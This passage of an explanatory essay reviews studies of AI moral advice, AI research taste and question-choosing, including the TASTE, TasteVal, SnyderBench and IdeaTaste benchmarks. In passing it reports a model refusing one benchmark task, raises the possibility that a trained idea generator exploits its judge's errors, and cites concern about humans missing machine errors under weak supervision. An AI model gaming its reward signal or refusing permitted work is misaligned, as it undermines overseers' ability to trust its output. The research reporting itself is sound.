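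In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) repeated the comparison with Appiah using GPT-4. They chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, so his answers couldn't have been in its training data. They also gave it one of his replies as an example of his style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 members of a panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical decisions.

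When raters saw one piece of advice at a time, they scored GPT-4's 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale of usefulness. That is an effect size of d = 0.08, or 8 per cent of a standard deviation, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. The result is compatible with no difference. When raters saw both answers and had to pick the more useful, they chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The rate was 59.6 per cent among people recruited online, 55.5 per cent among experts and 51.3 per cent among business students. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

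In the main experiment, 642 people recruited online saw dilemmas from the same set under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with the sources named | 46.8% |
| Both answers, with the sources hidden | 53.7% |

The last two rows differ only in whether participants knew who wrote each answer, so about seven percentage points of the resistance to the AI came from knowing the author. Some of the rise from the first row to the second may come from a change of question, since people who saw only the dilemma said whom they would want advice from, while the others said which answer was more useful. In four of the 20 dilemmas, seeing the answers made people less keen on the AI. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and in them Appiah had told the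 reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, separated the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of who people think wrote it. They collected verdicts and justifications from 30 people and two models in the GPT-3.5 family, then asked other people to guess the source of each answer and say whether they agreed with it. In dilemmas where the decision-maker would have to harm somebody directly, people agreed more with the models than with humans (d = 0.49), although this was clear for only the newer model. On questions with no moral content, they agreed more with humans (d = 0.58). Across all kinds of question, people agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not that belief was correct. They guessed the source correctly 64 per cent of the time for one model and 71 per cent for the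 other.

These studies fairly consistently found that people who don't know the source like models' moral advice at least as much as a professional's, with a small or modest preference for the models. However, they all tested old models. Both 2026 papers used models that OpenAI had released by March 2023, so we can't tell from them how people would rate moral advice from the models of 2026. Higher ratings seem likely, but part of the increase could come from further training on what people like, which may improve the style of the advice more than its content.

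### Bias in models' moral choices

A reader who rates a single answer can't see what the model would have said if the question had been worded differently. Researchers who ask the same question in several ways have found serious faults without needing to know the right answer. If a model recommends two incompatible outcomes for the same case, at least one recommendation is unsupported.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. In one scenario, a deer is badly injured and a friend is able to put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he will kill it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and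 then no, while someone who thinks it should live will answer no and then yes. If a model answers no both times, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, so the model's answers follow the wording and don't reflect a consistent view about the deer.

They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. The number in some model names is the size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

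| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

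In each family the larger model was less biased towards inaction, so the leading models of 2026, none of which are among these eight, may well do better. A low figure in the first column doesn't show that a model is consistent, though. Gemini-2.0-flash rarely answered no to both questions but often answered yes to both, which is just as inconsistent. Prompts to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes made models more likely to answer yes to both.

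The rates are also higher than they would be on a random set of dilemmas, because of how Lee and colleagues chose their scenarios. They had a language model answer 657 pairs in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the pairs where at least two of them consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The average rate of omission bias was about 30 per cent on these pairs and 17 per cent on a random selection from all 657. Models were therefore less reliable where moral theories conflict, which is probably also where many of Chang's hard choices lie. A system that passed such cases to a person would avoid many of these errors. Chang's view allows someone to choose either of two options that are on a par, so she wouldn't count every change of mind as a mistake. But a model hasn't committed to either option if its answer depends on whether the friend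 is waiting or about to act.

People show omission bias, but models seem to show more of it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than the people's did. In a further study with 490 people, most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer no however the question was phrased. A model with this bias might say no to both "Should I tell him?" and "Should I keep it from him?" Both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.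 Cheung and colleagues traced them mainly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which often includes training on human preferences.

Models' moral choices can also change for even less relevant reasons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views are unreliable. The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, two OpenAI models were each asked 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. o1-mini answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time. When asked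 whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' judgements about sacrificing one person to save five, although ChatGPT had no settled position. ChatGPT had produced arguments both for and against the sacrifice, and each participant read one or the other.

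### What a high rating can show

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the verdicts of thoughtful readers are some of the best evidence about the quality of moral advice. It is unclear whether the readers in these studies were thoughtful enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, objected that Appiah may have good reasons for an answer that people dislike when they read it quickly, and that their average opinion is no more reliable than his. Meincke and colleagues' panel of experts partly addresses this objection, but it was very small. Terwiesch himself told the magazine that a persuasive writer can also persuade readers that the advice is good.

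Researchers could do more to separate an answer's quality from its persuasiveness. They might have readers hear the best case against each answer before rating it, or ask people a year after they followed the advice whether they would follow it again. They could also show readers a model's answers to several versions of the same question. Someone who admired the model's advice to let the friend put the deer down might think less of it after learning that, for another version, the model would have advised her not to ask him to. Maier drew a similar lesson from his own results, telling PsyPost that people shouldn't rely uncritically on models whose answers look compelling on the surface.

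The ratings count against one version of the capability claim, which is that machines can't produce moral reasoning that people find worth having. They don't refute Smith's argument, because he could accept that GPT-4 writes better advice than Appiah and still say that nobody behind the text cares what happens to the reader. His view fits a comparison by Aharoni and colleagues, who note that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Whether an adviser cares may not matter to someone who needs only one good answer. It matters more to someone who has to rely on the adviser in situations neither of them has foreseen, which no one in these experiments had to do.

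The ratings also don't test the claim about authority, because an adviser doesn't decide. A man can ignore GPT-4's advice to report his brother. Weizenbaum objected to machines serving as judges or treating patients, and a person could prefer GPT-4's advice in this case and still refuse to let it sentence the brother. The comparison is incomplete even as a test of advice, because before either adviser sees the letter, the man has decided that what troubles him is a moral question and chosen which facts about his brother to leave out.

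## Judging which research proposals are better

Laboratories and funders have more research ideas than they can pay for, so someone has to judge which are worth pursuing before the results are known. People in AI often call this skill research taste. Two studies tested whether language models have it, with very different results. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model that picked the more cited of two papers 83 per cent of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave 19 models pairs of research proposals, and the best model picked the proposal a specialist preferred only 60 per cent of the time.

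### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by how often other papers cite it. They appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. On this view, researchers judge a paper whenever they decide whether to build on it.

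They started with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, a public archive, up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 70, but not one with 75. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

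The model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It makes eight attempts at each pair. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't, and the training algorithm compares it with the other attempts:

weight of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The model learns from rewards, without anyone telling it what makes a paper worth citing. Suppose six of its eight attempts at a pair are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The algorithm makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.58, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −1.73. If all eight are right, the algorithm learns nothing from that pair.

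The table gives results for a version with 30 billion parameters. A verdict counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |
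| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in the news and on social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for this task, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. With 1,000 pairs, the trained model's lead of 1.1 points could easily be luck, so it is safer to say that the training brought a fairly small model level with one of OpenAI's strong models.

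The model's accuracy still rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on papers that appeared after the release of the model it was built from, so it wasn't simply remembering famous papers. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when even the oldest had been out for less than 19 months. The result shows that the model can predict early popularity, which may be a poor guide to long-term impact. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years of neglect.

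Well-known authors and universities may also attract citations whatever the merit of their work. Scientific Judge isn't given authors' names, but an abstract might reveal which group wrote it. Tong and colleagues therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came out in the same field and quarter. They built another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training improved accuracy on both sets by 8.3 to 11.8 points, depending on the set and model size. So the model learned more than which authors are famous and which broad topics are popular, although it may still be picking up finer differences in fashion.

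Tong and colleagues report no scores for people on the same pairs. Their results therefore count against the claim that machines can't make such judgements at all, but they don't show whether an experienced physicist would do better.

### A tournament between ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. A proposed paper has no citations, so the reward has to come from Scientific Judge.

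For each starting paper, Scientific Thinker writes eight ideas, and a small version of Scientific Judge compares all 28 pairs of them. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins five gets 5/7. Training then makes Scientific Thinker more likely to write ideas like the winners.

In a test of the result, three other language models voted on pairs of ideas. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won 81.5 per cent of contests against its own untrained version, 61 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 43 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

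This is much weaker evidence than the results for Scientific Judge. The three voters predicted which idea would get more citations, as the judge had done during training, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Scientific Thinker may have learned to exploit the judge's errors, and the voters may share them. Citations also account for only part of the gain. Tong and colleagues trained another Thinker with the ordinary model they had built Scientific Judge from, and it still beat its untrained version 73 per cent of the time.

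### Asking researchers which proposal they prefer

Baig and colleagues used specialists' preferences instead of citations. Their benchmark, TASTE, covers AI safety research and measures taste as the ability to predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher in that field would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't covered. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

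Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their own scores, without having to agree. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Guessing would produce a match 50 per cent of the time.

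| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which happened in about a fifth of the comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 per cent, no better than a confident researcher alone, so the discussion probably did more than cancel out random variation.

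To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. These criteria left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. One researcher supplied the right answers for 38 of these.

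Human performance was estimated using scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. Often none of these researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, so the two scores came from different people. The higher score went to the "right" proposal 77 per cent of the time. Agreement with the set answer was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

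### How the models did

| Model | Score on TASTE |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing, and even this comparison favours it, because it had the best score of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have been about 60 per cent on average.

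Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. When it could see the research questions, it scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, compared with a human estimate of 76 per cent.

On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, however, Fable 5 scored 31 per cent, well below chance. Researchers and models had instructions to judge each proposal on its merits, not by how closely it answered the question, but on these pairs the models often chose the closer answer. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

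The scores also depend a good deal on the instructions and on which pairs are included. Opus 5 scored 51 per cent when asked to predict a particular researcher's scores and 62 per cent when asked for its own opinion. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, the human estimate falls to about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent, but the remaining 52 pairs are too few to be sure of that eight-point lead.

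In the comments on *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers could discuss their verdicts and the models couldn't. The author who replied agreed it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. He also argued that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. If so, neither the researchers' verdicts nor the models' were fully considered.

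### Why the results differ

Special training can't be the main reason Scientific Judge's results differ from those of the models on TASTE, which didn't have it. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on citations without that training, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 per cent on TASTE, so the tasks must be very different.

Scientific Judge compared abstracts, which usually report the results of finished work, while the models on TASTE compared proposals, which can report only what someone plans to do and hopes to find. An abstract may report that a method doubled the accuracy of earlier ones, which is a good reason to expect citations.

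For each question in TASTE, Opus 4.6 generated 80 ideas, and models graded them, chose three and polished the wording before any researcher saw them. This selection probably removed many of the ideas that a model would recognise as weak, and left differences that models find hard to see. That makes TASTE a demanding test, and perhaps an unfair one for judging how models would handle the ordinary mixture of good and bad proposals.

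Tests of this judgment also depend on what they measure. Citations show what a community took up, but researchers may cite a paper because it offers a convenient dataset, because hundreds of people work on the topic, or because they think it is wrong. A model can predict some of this without knowing whether the work was worth doing. A paper proving that a popular method can never work might save dozens of people years of effort and still get few citations, because they move on to something else. Models can also struggle to predict citations. *TastyBench*, an early attempt from 2025, found frontier models "quite bad" at predicting how fast papers collect them, and suggests that citations may be a poor measure of taste.

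Baig and colleagues asked Fable 5 to rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The model's own choices correlated strongly with its ratings of importance (0.75) and only weakly with its ratings of novelty (0.12). For the specialists' choices, the correlations with the model's ratings were 0.23 for importance and 0.36 for novelty. Fable 5 may therefore have scored lower partly because it weighed importance and novelty differently from the specialists. Nobody has carried out the projects, so we don't know whose priorities were better. Even the specialists' shared opinion could be wrong, particularly as all ten came from two organisations.

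Models can predict citations, and they also seem able to predict expert opinion when the experts largely agree and one paper is far better. Scientific Judge predicted which paper expert conference reviewers preferred 88.5 per cent of the time. Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores, and excluded those that divided the reviewers most. The median gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. To find out how much the choice of measure matters, someone could give specialists and models the same pairs of papers and compare their verdicts with the citations.

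### When researchers disagree

Before discussion, two researchers working alone agreed about which proposal was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is the figure hardest to reconcile with the view that judging proposals belongs to humans.

This doesn't mean that they had no skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each researcher identifies it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

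chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53 per cent then corresponds to each researcher being right about 62 per cent of the time. Agreement of 68 per cent, the figure when researchers were strongly confident after discussion, corresponds to 80 per cent. Researchers with weak skill can therefore agree only slightly more often than they would by guessing. However, 53 per cent is too close to 50 to rule out guessing, and researchers who share the same mistakes will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce.

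The formula also assumes that there is a right answer, which is exactly what is in doubt for qualitative value judgements. The recorded discussions give some idea of how much of the disagreement was about values. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23 per cent, the researchers expected different things to happen, such as whether a technique would work on new cases.
- In 21 per cent, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project.
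- In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9 per cent, one of them didn't know about earlier work.

The remaining disagreements came from confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question, and other causes. More time would fix many of the misreadings, and experiments could settle many of the disagreements about what would happen, which Agrawal and colleagues would class as disagreements about prediction. Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about what matters. Two careful researchers with good judgement might never settle those, so a laboratory that wants human judgement on such a proposal will get different answers from different people.

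Low agreement also makes it hard to compare people with machines. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred model-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. This may not mean the proposals were equally good, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. If they were choosing almost at random, the model-written proposals would win about half the comparisons regardless of quality.

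Real selection meetings may have the same problem. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the first round of selection for a research fellowship at Anthropic, without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attributed the result partly to hurried reviewing and partly to models' ability to write good proposals. A post from Anthropic cites a related worry about automated research, that people may miss a machine's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgement is flawed.

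TASTE therefore supports only a limited form of the comparative claim. Researchers probably judge better than mid-2026 models when they have discussed a proposal, feel sure of their view and see a large difference in quality. In most of the comparisons they were less sure, and they agreed with each other so little that a model's ability to match their preferences would be little evidence of how well it judges research.

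## Choosing the research question

Baig and colleagues collected proposals that each answered one of 45 set questions, so the people and models who judged them never had to find a question worth asking. Many researchers expect humans to keep doing that work. The essay *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks* lists taste in choosing questions among the things that are "not currently amenable to automation". The word "currently" limits this claim to the machines of its time, so a test of those machines could refute it. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, a former associate editor of the journal *Security Studies* expects competent empirical papers to become so easy to produce that the hard part will be knowing which questions are important.

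Such a test has to separate choosing a question from designing a study to answer it. Suppose Priya studies how children learn to read. She chooses a question when she decides to find out whether free school breakfasts help, rather than whether smaller classes do. She then designs a study by deciding to compare schools that won a breakfast grant in a lottery with schools that lost. *TastyBench* calls the first skill strategic taste (picking which mountain to climb) and the second tactical taste (choosing how to climb it).

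Choosing a research question isn't fully separate from investigating it. If the lottery covers only seven-year-olds in one city, Priya's design narrows her question to those children. She may also find halfway through that the breakfasts help only the girls, and decide that it would be better to ask why. But the distinction is clear enough to sort most of the tests researchers published in late 2026.

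### Designing experiments for a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark supplies the problems and tests the other two abilities. The eight tasks are from areas of AI development such as choosing a language model's training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data.

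The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't do better just because it programs better. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

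Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits, and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

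The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes on 70 points after 40 hours, and the model reaches 70 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes on 50 points after 40 hours, and the expert reached 50 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another would average 2. When a model is much older or newer than the experts' attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn first compare it with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 and then convert the result.

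They tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A researcher with that multiplier needs about 17 hours to get as far as the expert does in 40. OpenAI's older o1 model scored 0.07, so the expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. The recent speed-up is therefore in how soon models reach a good result, rather than in how good their best result is.

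The interval is wide because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, and there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because it sets the average of a model's attempts against the best expert's attempt. The models were also much cheaper, at $282 for an average attempt by Opus 5.5 versus $9,123 for one by an expert. But the tasks suit machines, because each has a quick and reliable score that the Researcher can use to check its progress.

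### How much of this is taste

Jaffe and Sherburn themselves raise the most direct objection to calling this ability taste, because they say the benchmark leaves out picking problems worth solving. They add that if this skill improves more slowly than the skills they measured, forecasts based on their trend will overestimate the speed of progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also doubt that the models had new ideas. They had another model, Claude Fable 5, sort 540 of the models' final solutions into four classes. A solution was "tuned" if it adjusted a known recipe, "composed" if it combined published methods, "modified" if it changed the structure of a published method, and "invented" if some part of it didn't exist in the literature. None of the solutions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that progress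 so far has come from tuning and adapting, and may slow if further gains need new ideas.

However, under the same classification, 20 per cent of the experts' solutions were tuned, 72 per cent composed, 8 per cent modified and none invented, so the result can't show that only people invent. Either the tasks didn't call for invention or 40 hours on one chip was too little for anyone to invent a solution.

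There is better evidence of a human advantage in interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. Models have become better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which helps researchers avoid wasting time. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

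In the main test, people supplied the criterion as well as the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but couldn't see it or learn how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder versions. In almost every attempt, the models made their own tests. Opus 5 often built them from public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. So the stronger model could work out a usable criterion, although it was trying to guess one that a person had already chosen.

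### Competing with a political scientist

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI on both the work the claim reserves for humans and the work it assigns to machines. They did so in political science, which they describe as much messier than AI development. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, with the political economist Jim Snyder, who was one of Hall's advisers and has often coauthored papers with him.

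Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, as examples of good taste, and then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. It had to choose the question as well as the design. This produced more than 260 usable proposals. The graders were language models and doctoral candidates in American politics, chosen because they didn't know Snyder's work well. They saw pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. For each pair they answered two questions:

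- Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
- Which proposal would teach us more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, assuming that nobody knew the answers yet?

The assumption in the second question is needed because many of Snyder's papers are decades old. (At another point Hall and Myers describe graders as assuming that the answers *were* known, which is presumably a slip.)

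The graders preferred the design of GPT-4's proposals to that of Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder on design, but almost all the leading models released since then did better. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the states. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected, much as random assignment does in a trial. For example, to learn how winning an election affects a politician's later career, a researcher can compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost.

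The graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than those in leading political science, and most of the newest models did not beat Snyder on this measure.

Both results need some adjustment. Methods for studying cause and effect have improved since many of Snyder's papers came out, and a model released in 2026 has learned from the later work. Snyder also had to find the data and carry out each study, while a model can propose a natural experiment without checking that the data exist. Earlier research by Si and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Experts at first rated models' ideas above people's, but according to *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the models' lead narrowed once someone carried the ideas out.

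The comparison of questions probably also favours Snyder because his entries were highly cited papers from a long career, while each model's entries were all the usable proposals from 15 attempts. Entering only each model's best proposals might be fairer, but if a person picked them, the test would no longer show whether the model could choose a good question without help.

### Whether a question can be better

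The doctoral candidates in SnyderBench did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers conclude that it is hard to see how AI could outperform people at this, and wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful target. They also suggest that a good question might be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something we value because a human made it.

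The relational explanation doesn't fit their own test very well. The graders didn't know who wrote each proposal, so they can't have preferred Snyder's questions because he is human, unless they could tell from the style.

Weak agreement among graders doesn't rule out a real difference in quality, as with the researchers who scored proposals for Baig and colleagues. Each grader might favour Snyder's questions only slightly, but his lead would still be obvious over several hundred comparisons. If the graders' preferences were random, neither side would have had a lead. Reducing that lead could therefore be a goal for a model, even though no single grader's verdict is very reliable.

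Some researchers' preferences among ideas are also consistent enough for a machine to learn. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral researchers each rate 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. They trained a reward model on each researcher's ratings, and others on ratings from three language models. They tested how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a researcher preferred, using requests outside the training set.

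| Whose ratings the reward model learned from | Accuracy on researcher 1's preferences | Accuracy on researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two researchers evidently had much of their taste in common, and the language models shared much less of it. But two people are far too few to represent researchers in general. They were also choosing among answers to someone else's request, which is closer to judging designs than to finding a question. When Gu and colleagues used the reward models to train small idea generators, one researcher preferred the ideas from their own generator to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs and the other did in 17 of 30, which could easily be luck.

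### Comparing proposals with later papers

Zhong and colleagues judged AI research proposals against researchers' later choices, at least at first, rather than asking for opinions. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with the papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

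They measured the match in two ways. One, citation matching, calculates the overlap between two documents by dividing the number of sources that both cite by the number that either cites. If a proposal cites 30 sources, a paper cites 40, and 10 appear in both, the overlap is 10/60, or 17 per cent. Each proposal is matched to its closest paper and each paper to its closest proposal, and the score is high only if the matches are close in both directions. Agents therefore can't score well by all imitating one small area of the field.

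Idea matching compares what the documents propose. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, another model checks whether any of the five most similar proposals matches it under each heading. A match counts for more under headings where human papers rarely match one another.

On average, the agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when they are compared with one another on the same measures. It is low because researchers rarely do the same thing. In machine learning systems, for example, it is 13.6 out of 100 for ideas, and 18 per cent of that is about 2.4. Neither telling the agents more about their field nor having them produce up to 17 times as many proposals closed much of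 the gap.

The agents' proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI research taste is weak mainly in turning a direction into a concrete approach, and less so in finding the direction.

Judging AI proposals by whether they match human papers penalises an AI for proposing a better question that nobody had asked. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored lower than the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper got the worst reviews, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But a few could still be excellent despite the low average, and reviewers may overlook the same questions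 as the rest of their field.

Another odd result is that an older model matched people best. In machine learning systems, among agents that could read one another's earlier proposals, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95 for ideas, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.30 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 2.32. Matching seems to depend partly on something other than taste, such as how vaguely a proposal describes its plan, though newer models might simply have worse taste.

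### Why the two tests seem to conflict

In SnyderBench, the newest models were good at designs and worse at questions, while in IdeaTaste, the agents came closer to people on problems than on approaches. These results conflict much less once we distinguish making choices similar to other researchers' from making better ones.

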